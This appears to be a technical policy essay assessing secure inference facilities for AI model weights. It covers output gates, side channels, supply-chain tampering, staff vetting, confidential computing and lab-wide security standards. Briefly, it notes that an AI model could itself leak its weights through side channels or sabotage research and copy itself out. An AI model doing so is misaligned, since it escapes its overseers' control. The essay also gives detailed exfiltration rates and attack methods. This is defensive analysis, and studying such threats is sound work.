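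Engineers can avoid this dependence by building the gate as a fixed circuit and verifying its design directly. They would still need evidence that the manufactured chip matches the design and that nobody has tampered with it.

Many proofs can miss leaks through timing because they treat a system as a sequence of events and leave out how long each one takes. If an intruder on the inference server can send each answer at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, the choice of moment conveys about 10 bits. That would barely help in stealing a terabyte of weights, but 26 answers could leak a 256-bit encryption key to someone who can only watch the encrypted line outside the facility.

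A designer can remove this channel by making the gate send one record every 26 seconds, or about 3,300 a day. If no answer is ready, the gate sends a dummy record, which nobody without the key can distinguish from a real one after encryption. An eavesdropper then sees the same pattern every day regardless of what happens inside. This gives the facility close to strict noninterference toward the eavesdropper, though it cannot have that property toward its users. Answers may be delayed by up to 26 seconds, even when the facility is otherwise idle. To prove the property, engineers have to include the clock in their model, and the clock must not depend on anything the computation realm controls.

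*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) addresses the same weakness in a different setting. It proposes recording fingerprints of all data that enters or leaves an AI cluster, so that an auditor can later check for undisclosed work. Checks on recorded data cannot find information hidden in the timing or electrical form of the signals, so the proposal adds a gateway device that removes it, along with any data hidden in network protocol headers. Proving a limit on leaks requires some device like this, because the count of possible outcomes has to include everything an observer can measure.

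### What these proofs cannot establish about the model

All of these proofs concern the systems that run the model. Even a perfect proof of the inference software would show only that it performs the model's calculations correctly. If someone had poisoned the training data, the facility would still run the poisoned model as specified.

Researchers can prove narrow facts about small neural networks, for instance that a slight change to an image does not alter how a network classifies it. But nobody has a mathematical specification of good advice for a hurricane evacuation or an accurate assessment of an intercepted message. Keles notes that in ordinary software, databases have clean mathematical rules, but correctness gets harder to define the closer a layer is to its users. A language model's answers are about as close to users as any software layer, so their correctness is particularly hard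 to define.

Therefore, even if engineers prove every boundary device correct, NIST's case for continuous monitoring still applies to the model, and an analyst still has to decide whether to believe what the model writes.

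## Protecting the hardware, the building and the people with access

The proofs about the output gate do not cover the manufactured chip or other ways for data to leave the building, and a state can exploit both. A supplier could deliver an altered chip. An antenna next door could pick up radio signals from the servers, which a diode does not block. A technician could run a cable around the gate or leave with a drive.

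RAND says little about these dangers in its summary. It lists restricted physical access among the operating limits and asks for minimal, purpose-built features, but does not specify suppliers, shielding or staff vetting. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is much more detailed. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for labs approaching fully automated AI research, though most of its physical measures would suit an SIDC too. They started with measures such as construction and chip procurement, which take years to arrange and so can't be left until the need is urgent.

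### Where someone can tamper with a component

A server's parts pass through many companies. A chip designer combines its own circuit designs with ones licensed from other companies. A factory makes the chip, and another company often packages and tests it. A server maker mounts it on a board with memory, network adapters and a management controller, each with its own supplier and often its own firmware. Distributors then store and ship the machines, and later repairs bring in more parts.

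Tampering with chips at the factory is hard, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added there can bypass every other security mechanism. Altering firmware in a warehouse takes less effort and can be nearly as useful to an attacker. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, acknowledges that management controllers often run third-party firmware and that a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect.

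Selling fake parts is easier still. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online vendors of military-grade chips for part numbers that did not exist. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) reports that the office received at least 40 offers from vendors in China and obtained bogus parts from a handful of them. An SIDC's owner could avoid such vendors by buying directly from manufacturers, but manufacturers also buy parts from suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want security terms to bind subcontractors as well, and checks to extend to fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers.

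The building's power equipment is also a supply chain risk. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warns that China controls the industries that make most data center generators and transformers, and could delay replacements after an attack. An SIDC might survive a delay if its users can tolerate interruptions. Doctored power equipment is more worrying because power cables can carry data out of the building.

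### What inspection can find

Inspectors can compare a delivered part with a trusted reference by examining it by eye, X-raying it, testing it electrically and reading out its firmware. These checks work well for detecting an extra component on a circuit board or a relabeled chip, but badly for detecting a change inside an advanced chip. NVIDIA's Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors, and an ordinary X-ray would not reveal a small circuit hidden among them. To look for one, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it, and compare what it finds with the maker's full design.

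Because thorough checks are slow or destructive, an owner would check only a sample. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the formula. If an attacker has altered a fraction *p* of the devices and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered device is

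1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an attacker has altered 5% of a facility's 1,000 servers, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of catching at least one altered server. If the attacker altered only one server, the chance falls to 6%. These figures assume that a check always finds the alteration. For tampering buried deep in the hardware, MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or attackers have the advantage, even when inspectors take the equipment apart. Tearing down ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware each time.

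A single altered chip is of limited use for stealing a frontier model, because operators spread the model over many chips and each holds only part of the weights. But every chip contributes to each answer, so one altered chip may be enough to corrupt the output.

### Several suppliers and custom parts

Buying from several suppliers can help or hurt security, depending on how the owner combines the parts. On links between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, so an eavesdropper has to defeat both. An owner could also run each request on two brands of AI chip and compare the results. An attacker would then have to alter both brands in the same way to escape notice. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes similarly repeating calculations on diverse hardware to check compliance with AI agreements.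 But a second brand makes theft easier, because both sets of chips hold the weights and a thief needs to compromise only one. The two brands may also come from the same factory, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips.

Custom parts make the most sense for the boundary devices. They fit both RAND's concept-to-circuit method and the special-purpose design that Comer and Young chose. A gate that handles 930 bits per second does not need a modern chip. Engineers could have its chip made on an old production line, with transistors large enough for a laboratory to photograph and compare with the verified design. They could order 100 chips, destroy half in testing and install only chips from the same batch.

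The US government runs a Trusted Foundry program for sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only when working on government contracts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting against highly capable states could also require compartmentalized supply chains, in which each supplier learns as little as possible about the whole. They add that some of these measures might require government support and years of preparation.

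### AI chips that outsiders cannot verify

These measures don't solve the problem with AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's calculations. The owner has to buy them from a commercial maker, and only the maker has the full design.

Thiergart and colleagues say an accelerator should reject firmware without the maker's signature, keep the rest of the server out of its memory, encrypt its traffic with other accelerators, and detect physical tampering. Current products do not fully provide these protections. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's main processor, and commercial makers do not claim that their products resist physical attacks. Buyers have to request such features years before a chip goes into production, so a facility built now would have to do without some of them. RAND's claim that SIDCs can use proven technologies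 is therefore weakest for accelerators. Although they have a long record of working, no outsider has shown that they are free of hidden functions.

Owners can test a sample of the hardware before accepting delivery, for instance by trying to load unsigned firmware. A device that passes has blocked that attempt, but it could still contain a hidden circuit that waits for a secret signal.

Hiding which chips the owner will receive may help prevent tampering. If the owner buys through an intermediary and picks at random from ordinary stock, an attacker has to tamper with a large share of the maker's output, and another customer may notice. Ordering chips with extra security features removes this protection, because the special order identifies the shipment.

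### A demonstration on NVIDIA hardware

On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published research on what an attacker could do from the layers of software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors that a running model depends on. According to Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), NVIDIA took part in the demonstration. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the easiest target as the host, the ordinary computer that runs the model and controls the AI chips.

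*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, says researchers remotely altered a model's weights and raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It also says an altered model advised someone with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium said that such an attack can take less than a minute, that users see no sign of it, and that other makers' hardware is also vulnerable.

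Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this finding. It sells monitoring for AI data centers, and ten months earlier it had announced that it was joining an NVIDIA program for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA's spokesperson said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them. But 何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and university research is consistent with them. Osborne (2026), in *AI’s hidden attack surface*, describes a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping one bit of memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can have this effect because flipping it can greatly change a stored number. In a common 16-bit format, for example, changing one particular bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

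Users would notice a collapse like the one in Toronto, but probably not a slightly higher estimate of the chance of an invasion, which is the kind of thing an intelligence agency would ask about.

An SIDC has no remote login, so changing the weights after they are loaded would require a doctored component or someone on site. The weight storage realm would miss the change because it checks the fingerprint before it loads the weights. Reloading from the master copy would remove the altered weights, but altered firmware could change them again. Repeating the trial questions would catch only changes in the subjects they cover. Comparing results from separate machines would work better, provided the attacker has not altered both sets of machines.

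### Building to the standard for intelligence secrets

For AI facilities, Thiergart and colleagues adapt parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the 2010 directive that sets US rules for rooms holding the most closely guarded intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, with no gaps around pipes or ducts and, where safety codes allow, no windows. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorized person. Motion sensors cover the interior, and wireless devices must stay outside.

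The directive also requires guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers and within 5 minutes if they are in the open. In an SIDC, the weights sit in readable form in the chips' memory day and night, so the 5-minute deadline seems the right one. Guards therefore have to be close by, and minimal presence can apply only to the protected rooms.

Cables leaving the enclosure need hardened, alarmed conduit. The intelligence rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but Thiergart and colleagues extend it to all traffic from the systems that hold weights.

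ICD 705 mainly suits offices, where the secrets are documents, screens and conversations. A single rack of current AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, so an AI data center needs far more power and cooling than an office, and each cable, duct and pipe that supplies them has to pass through the enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may require updating the directive with additions for AI data centers. They leave open whether a company can credibly certify its own building.

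Door records, cameras and alarms would reveal most break-ins, but not a device that builders hid in the walls. In 1985 the United States halted work on its new embassy in Moscow because Soviet builders had embedded listening devices in the structure. An SIDC's owner has to vet the construction crew and inspect the building before closing the walls.

### Leaks through air, power cables and water

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves, and its power use changes with the work it is doing. US agencies use the code name TEMPEST for the study and control of such emissions. Some leaks are accidental, but the larger danger to the weights is malicious code or a hidden device that deliberately uses these effects to send data past the output gate. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might do this itself.

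MIRI's survey collects rates that researchers have achieved in experiments. The last two columns apply these rates to the earlier example model, which has a trillion one-byte weights.

| Route | Rate | Equipment at the sending end | Full copy | Copy 1/50 the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound through 6 cm of steel | 17 Mbit/s | Purpose-built transmitter | 5 days | 3 hours |
| Radio through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kbit/s | Ordinary memory chips | 2.5 years | 19 days |
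| Power line | 1 kbit/s | Ordinary processor | 254 years | 5 years |
| Magnetic field through a metal enclosure | 40 bit/s | Ordinary processor | 6,300 years | 127 years |

Most of these signals fade over a short distance. Through an ordinary metal computer case, the radio signal reached about 3 meters, and the magnetic one worked at 1.5 meters. A guarded strip of empty land around the building therefore removes many of the places where an attacker could put a receiver. Power cables and cooling pipes are a bigger problem because they can carry a signal much farther. MIRI estimates that an electrical signal in the cooling water alone could carry hundreds of kilobits per second.

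Even the slowest channel in the table could send a 256-bit encryption key in under seven seconds. An attacker who had secretly copied the encrypted drives on their way to the facility would need only that key to decrypt the copies. Designers therefore have to keep keys in separate hardware that the main processors cannot read.

### What shielding and noise achieve

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most data that any such channel can carry:

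*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

*C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* is the range of frequencies in hertz, *S* is the strength of the signal at the receiver, and *N* is the strength of the noise. A defender can reduce *S* with metal shielding or increase *N* by adding noise.

For the racks that handle weights, Thiergart and colleagues require enclosures that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. If an intruder could use a billion hertz of radio spectrum, and the unshielded signal would arrive as strong as the background noise, the intruder could send at most a billion bits per second. Shielding of 62 decibels would cut that limit to about 900 bits per second, close to the output gate's rate. Shielding of 100 decibels would cut it to one bit every seven seconds, which is still enough to send a key in half an hour.

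Sheet steel one millimeter thick blocks radio waves of this kind almost completely, so leaks occur at doors, vents and cable openings. MIRI reports that existing enclosures have reduced signals by 100 decibels in tests across much of the radio range, but an enclosure for AI racks also has to let through large amounts of air and power.

Power cables are the hardest to deal with. Filters can remove high frequencies but have to pass the 60-hertz current, and commercial ones typically let through signals up to several thousand hertz. MIRI calculates that up to 67 kbit/s could still leak through each cable, or 4.3 Mbit/s across the 64 cables of an eight-rack unit. It proposes adding random noise that only the defender knows and can subtract when listening for hidden signals. MIRI expects this to leave tens of bits per second on each cable. At 20 bits per second each, the 64 cables would still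 carry 1,280 bits per second, more than the output gate releases. An owner building from scratch could instead avoid running power cables through the shield by having a motor outside turn a generator inside through a nonconducting shaft. This would waste some electricity, and slow changes in the load might still be visible outside.

Cooling water is easier to isolate. Letting it fall through air into a tank inside the enclosure interrupts both sound and electrical signals. Air gaps between racks and vibration-damping mounts beneath them keep sound from traveling through solids.

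MIRI estimates that the parts for its whole scheme would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth $32 million, not counting guards and inspections. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and MIRI says users should build and attack a prototype before relying on the design. MIRI also designed the scheme for a different purpose, checking compliance with international AI agreements. In that setting, a government that cheats loses if inspectors catch it once, and a leak of a few kilobits per second is tolerable. An SIDC's attacker may not mind being discovered after the theft, and a leak of 5 kbit/s would be enough to steal the smallest compressed copy in a year. However, MIRI had to plan for a building that the adversary owns, while an SIDC's owner controls the site and can include shielding in the design from the start.

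Inspectors can find a failing shield by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much signal gets out. They should repeat the test regularly, because door seals wear and technicians drill holes. Permanent receivers inside the enclosure may also pick up a hidden transmitter. But an eavesdropper who only listens leaves no trace, so the owner might never learn of a leak.

### Vetting the people who can enter

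The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists sophisticated insiders alongside states in its threat model for frontier AI data centers. These threats overlap when a state recruits an insider.

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone completes a background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and references. People at the highest level, who can enter the protected rooms unescorted, go through a new check every 13 months and accept restrictions on later employment.

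A private company can vet staff using only sources that the law lets it consult, whereas a government can also search its own intelligence files, which might show that an applicant's old friend works for a foreign service. US law bars most private employers from requiring lie detector tests, which intelligence agencies use despite doubts about their accuracy. Thiergart and colleagues question whether companies can monitor staff closely enough in California and Illinois, which have strict privacy laws, and ask how companies could screen people who are not US citizens. They don't know whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legislation. Vetting is easier for an SIDC that serves an intelligence agency than for a commercial lab, because the agency could sponsor government clearances for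 the staff.

Government vetting has also missed spies. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two lie detector tests while spying for Moscow, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied on and off for two decades. Some insiders give themselves away through grievances and conflicts at work, but a trained agent would try to seem content.

### Two people at a time, and as few as possible

Because vetting is unreliable, Thiergart and colleagues require two top-level people to be present whenever anyone is in the protected rooms. Everyone else, including a supplier's repair technician, needs a continuous escort.

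This rule is much more effective with a small staff. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of being a foreign agent, independently of the others. Among 200 people, the chance of at least one agent is 87%, and the chance of at least two is 60%. Among 10 people, those chances fall to 10% and 0.4%. The 1% is a guess, and a foreign service would try harder to recruit each of ten people than each of 200. It might also recruit a married couple or two close friends, in which case the chances would not be independent. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for two agents to arrange to work together.

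Repairs are slower as a result. Keeping two people on site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. With a staff of ten, the owner would more likely leave the rooms empty and send in a pair once a week, so a fault would wait three and a half days on average. If only the manufacturer's technician can fix it, the wait is longer and an outsider has to come in. People are also most tempted to skip the rules when they are under pressure to restore service.

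The second person has to understand the work, because a guard who watches a technician replace a circuit board cannot tell whether the new board is genuine or whether the technician has moved a cable to bypass a diode. Two qualified technicians could check each other, but they are scarce. The owner can rely on them less by having someone else issue the spare parts, searching everyone on the way out, and comparing the wiring with photographs after each visit. These checks would catch most stolen drives and misplaced cables, but would probably miss a part that looks genuine but was altered before it reached the storeroom.

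## Choosing between this design and its alternatives

An SIDC's owner has to pay for a special building, custom boundary devices and a staff who enter only in pairs, and the model inside has few connections and runs on fixed software. Many owners would prefer something cheaper or more flexible. The two main alternatives are confidential computing, which protects a model on servers in an ordinary data center, and the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which protects an entire AI laboratory. An owner can compare them with RAND's design by which attacker each is meant to stop, what the owner has to trust, how convenient it is, and whether it allows research and training.

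### Confidential computing in an ordinary data center

Data centers usually encrypt data on disks and networks, but chips normally have to decrypt it before they can calculate with it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), methods for calculating directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI inference. On an ordinary server, an administrator can therefore read the weights and the users' requests from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using hardware to protect an area of memory from outside access, even by the server's owner.

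Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a cloud company's servers without letting the cloud company copy the weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe most of the steps for NVIDIA's chips:

1. The developer encrypts the weights, uploads them, and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The server starts up. Each piece of software checks the digital signature of the next before running it, and the hardware records a fingerprint of each piece.
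3. The main processor creates a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts and closes to all other software on the server.
4. The protected machine and the AI chip agree on a secret key. After that, data passes between them only in encrypted form, with a tag that reveals any change and a counter that stops an attacker from replaying old messages.
5. The hardware produces an attestation, which is a list of the recorded fingerprints, signed with a key that the manufacturer built in.
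6. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the developer's approved list. If they match, it releases the decryption key to the protected machine.
7. The protected machine decrypts the weights and the model starts answering requests. Users can check the attestation too before they send anything.
8. At shutdown, the system clears the AI chip and destroys the temporary keys.

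Confidential computing is meant to stop both the cloud company's administrators and an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system. It is also convenient. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says a protected system runs at 98% of the speed of an unprotected one. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that customers can protect any model without changing its code, and that the protection covers a whole rack of the newest chips. Both are sales material, but even a much larger slowdown would be minor compared with the limits of an SIDC. Developers can also use confidential computing for training and research.

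The owner still has to trust the makers of the processor and the AI chip, their signing keys, and all the code inside the protected area. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that would remove the need to trust the main processor.

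### Attacks by someone who can touch the server

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's system is meant to stop basic physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory or to the wiring between chips to read the data, but not sophisticated ones. However, NVIDIA relies on the processor's maker to protect the main memory, and in October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed how to defeat that protection.

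The researchers placed a device called an interposer between the server and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data. When a piece of data had only a few possible values, they could match each value to its encrypted form and build a dictionary of them. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its protection, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position. The attack also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which depends on the processor's protected machines. An attacker who can fake an attestation could get the key service to release the weights' key to an unprotected machine.

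Few criminals could get an interposer into a large data center, but a state could recruit a technician. RAND's 2024 report recommended confidential computing for levels 4 and 5, but as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, it set three conditions: the hardware has to resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights has to originate in the protected area and stay there, and auditors have to approve the code in advance. Commercial products do not yet meet the first condition. An SIDC's walls and guards would help keep interposers out, so its owner could still add confidential computing as an inner layer of defense.

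### What went wrong in November 2026

Several companies sell confidential computing as a way to keep users' requests private. In November 2026, some of them had serious security problems that attackers could exploit without breaking the encryption.

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in requests to AI hosting companies and watched for anyone who tried to use them. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers had stolen requests from three providers. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosting companies, dropped all three. It also stopped listing 125 endpoints, the addresses that receive requests, as eligible for its promise that providers keep no data.

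In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) identifies one of the three as Phala, which sells only confidential inference. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for software developers, and the attackers also used a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Miller thinks the protection would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

Between November 6 and 8, an attacker exploited a flaw inside NEAR AI's protected area to run malicious code. The company used SGLang, an open-source inference program whose function for updating weights can turn incoming data into running code. NEAR AI had not set the password that is supposed to protect this function, and a flaw in its own software let an outside request through. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests on that server,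 including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users. Attestation does not prevent this kind of attack because it identifies the running code without checking that it is safe.

In August, the app developer teemoon had noted that the function required no password, but it missed the other steps in the attack. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a flaw at another company, Venice, that would let anyone controlling its servers swap the encryption key and read the answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025.

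These are small companies, and providers of this kind handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. A large developer could afford better audits, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. But a top-priority state operation would have far more people looking for the same kinds of mistakes.

### A standard for a whole laboratory

The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft standard for companies that train frontier models, whose researchers constantly change the software and the weights. The task force started in March 2025 and wants labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. About 100 people from AI labs, government and data center companies work on the technical side. Thiergart and colleagues thank security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic for their contributions, though this doesn't mean either company endorses the draft.

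The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. It covers 43 controls in 10 families, the largest being system and communications protection (11 controls) and supply chain risk (9). Labs would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, but those standards are not enough by themselves. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common ones were not designed for AI training.

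Under the draft, the lab's main network has no connection to the outside. It can include offices and data centers in different cities, joined by encrypted links. The network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated areas that hold the weights and every system that reads them directly. Each enclave must be in a single building and may not connect directly to another enclave by network, and hardware limits how much data can leave it.

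Suppose an AI model designs an experiment to improve its successor. The model runs in an enclave, and its code leaves over the capped link. The lab runs that code on a confined machine in the main network, without a full human review, and returns the results to the model. This keeps research fast, and malicious code in the experiment has no direct access to the weights. If an experiment needs to read the weights, for instance to study how the model stores a fact, the lab must test and sign the code before running it inside the enclave.

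An SIDC is easier to secure than a lab because little in it changes. Engineers can check its software once, compare the weights with a fixed fingerprint, and base the outbound limit on the length of the answers. A lab gets new code every day and has to bring in huge amounts of outside data. Training keeps changing the weights, so an intruder's alteration could look like an ordinary result of training. Many employees also need access for their research.

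Automated research adds another danger because the model itself writes code and could try to sabotage the work or copy itself out of the data center. Thiergart and colleagues count such a model as a kind of insider threat. Many of their defenses against states would also help against it, but this version has no measures specifically for it.

The cap on outbound data would make it much harder to train one model at several sites. Standard training methods repeatedly exchange updates about as large as the weights, so a cap low enough to prevent theft of the weights would also block these updates. Thiergart and colleagues tentatively suggest carrying updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day instead. They have not yet set a value for the cap, and they are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state.

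The isolated network also cannot serve the public. A company that wants to sell access to its model has to run another copy elsewhere, with whatever security that place has. Public sales would matter less if, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, research inside the lab accounts for a growing share of a model's value, but a thief could still take the public copy.

### The argument over RAND's facility

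Comer and Young gave no data for their view that general-purpose systems with added controls have "limited upside," but a calculation supports it. Suppose a system has 100 independent weak points and the controls stop 99% of attacks on each. An attacker who tries them all has a 63% chance of getting through at least one. Removing 90 of the weak points cuts that to about 10%. The controls would have to stop 99.9% of attacks on each weak point to get the same result with all 100 in place.

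The NEAR AI incident is a good example. A company that often changes its models needs a function for updating weights, but a facility with a fixed model does not. Designers who followed RAND's concept-to-circuit method would have left the function out, so security would not have depended on someone remembering the password. The argument is weaker for the commercial AI chips and their software, because designers cannot simplify them in the same way.

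The case against an SIDC is that it would protect few of the models at risk. Companies are still developing their most valuable models or selling access to them, and an SIDC allows neither. OpenRouter alone processes about 25 trillion tokens a day, presumably counting requests as well as responses, while the output gate from the earlier examples would release about 2 million a day. Money and scarce security experts might therefore do more good in ordinary data centers, where a modest improvement could protect many more models. RAND is working on such improvements too. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists a RAND talk on an SL3 standard in the same session as the SL5 Task Force's draft.

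The critics are right that SIDCs would do little to reduce the theft of weights across the industry, but the benefit to an intelligence agency that mainly wants to keep its questions private and get reliable answers doesn't depend much on how many models they protect. Labs may also benefit somewhat, because a Weight Enclave needs a hardware limit on outbound data much like the one in an SIDC.

### Losses the facility cannot prevent

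A perfect SIDC would still leave several ways to steal or misuse what the developer created. The most obvious is to steal the weights before they reach the SIDC. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, said that researchers sometimes still have weights on their own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common. A 2025 report covered by TIME found that neither existing data centers nor AI labs could prevent a state from stealing model weights. Backups are another weak point.

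An SIDC does the most to protect weights when the developer's own security is already strong. Suppose, hypothetically, that the developer has a 20% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and an ordinary data center running a second copy has an independent 10% chance. The combined risk is 28%. Replacing the data center with an SIDC that has a 0.1% chance reduces the combined risk only to about 20%. If the developer's own risk were 1%, the same change would reduce the combined risk from about 11% to about 1%.

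Research insights are even harder to contain. RAND wants an SIDC to protect algorithms, but an SIDC can protect only the copies inside it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights also exist in documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and that a spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They list 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories, and propose five security levels modeled on the ones for weights. They mainly recommend compartmentalization, or dividing the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete insight. The developer has to do this at its own offices, and doing so slows research because colleagues can no longer share freely.

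A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

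CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes how the companies allegedly spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms. Some requests went through cloud companies and resellers, which made the pattern harder for any one company to detect. The agencies advised developers to improve detection, change the responses they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with each other. In February, Anthropic had linked three of the companies to more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

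Distillation on that scale would be very difficult through an SIDC. At 3,300 answers a day, 16 million answers would take 13 years, even if nobody else used the model, and the distiller would first need control of a vetted user's terminal. But the facility offers no protection against distillation if the developer also sells the same model to the public, because a distiller can open accounts on the public service. Copying a narrow skill may also take far fewer answers. If an agency's model has one secret specialty, a few days of answers might be enough to teach much of it to another model.

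Finally, vetted users can misuse the model. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told the Senate in April that leading US companies monitor for misuse such as cyberattacks and scams with mixed success, and must balance preventing it against keeping access easy. In an SIDC, the developer cannot monitor requests because the facility is designed to keep them secret. The output gate would release a plan for illegal surveillance just as it would release a translation. The agency's own records of requests are a weak safeguard if its leaders are misusing the model. An outside inspector could read the records, but that would give one more person access to the agency's secrets.

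### Which design suits which owner

| | Confidential computing | SL5 Task Force's draft | RAND's SIDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker it is meant to stop | Intruders in the server's software, cloud administrators and basic physical attackers | Top-priority state operations | Top-priority state operations |
| What the owner must trust | Chip makers and all code in the protected area | Outbound limits, signed code, chip makers, the buildings and many staff | Boundary devices, the building and a few staff; for correct answers, also the AI chips |
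| Ease of use | Close to an ordinary cloud service | Researchers work on an isolated network; no public access | Few users, limited connections, fixed software |
| Research and training | Yes | Yes, its main purpose | No |

A hospital group might want a model to summarize patient records. Its main worries are criminals and curious administrators, and its doctors need answers within seconds. If 5,000 doctors each request 20 summaries a day, they need 100,000 answers a day, about 30 times the output gate's limit. The group does not own the weights, so it has no reason to accept that limit to protect them. Confidential computing is the sensible choice, provided that the group's own software checks the attestations, the provider has turned off every bypass mode, and professionals have audited the code. The group would still be exposed to a state that could tamper with the servers, but few states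 would make summaries of patient records a top priority.

An intelligence agency with a model for analyzing intercepted messages has different needs. Suppose the agency adapted an open-weight model with secret documents on its own classified network. If 200 analysts each ask ten questions a day, the total of 2,000 answers is within the limit. A rival state would go to great lengths to read the questions or alter the answers. The adapted model has no public version to distill, and the agency controls the weights before delivery. An SIDC suits this agency well as long as the agency can use the same model for months at a time. Retraining every week on new intercepts would require something closer to a Weight Enclave.

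## Getting a facility built and accepted

The intelligence agency in that example could not buy a ready-made SIDC. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so its claim that such facilities "can be implemented today" seems to mean that an owner could start work now without waiting for an invention, not that finished plans exist.

### From "not possible" to "today"

In 2024, RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It did not think off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND had left measures that needed novel research out of the benchmark, so engineers had a fair idea of how to develop the missing measures but had not yet done so.

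An SIDC changes the conditions behind that judgment because it has limited connections and purpose-built boundary devices. For models in production, RAND had recommended developing an AI version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and others use to hold encryption keys. Other computers can use the box to sign or decrypt messages, but they cannot get the key from it. An SIDC protects a model's weights in much the same way, at the scale of a building.

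The narrower scope also makes two disputes among RAND's experts easier to settle. Some considered limits on output rates an incredibly useful defense, while others said they did not work and would severely harm legitimate use. That harm is much smaller when the users are 200 analysts rather than millions of customers. Some experts also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others thought infeasible. That limit may be infeasible at a lab with hundreds of researchers, but it is easier to meet at an SIDC, which might have a staff of ten.

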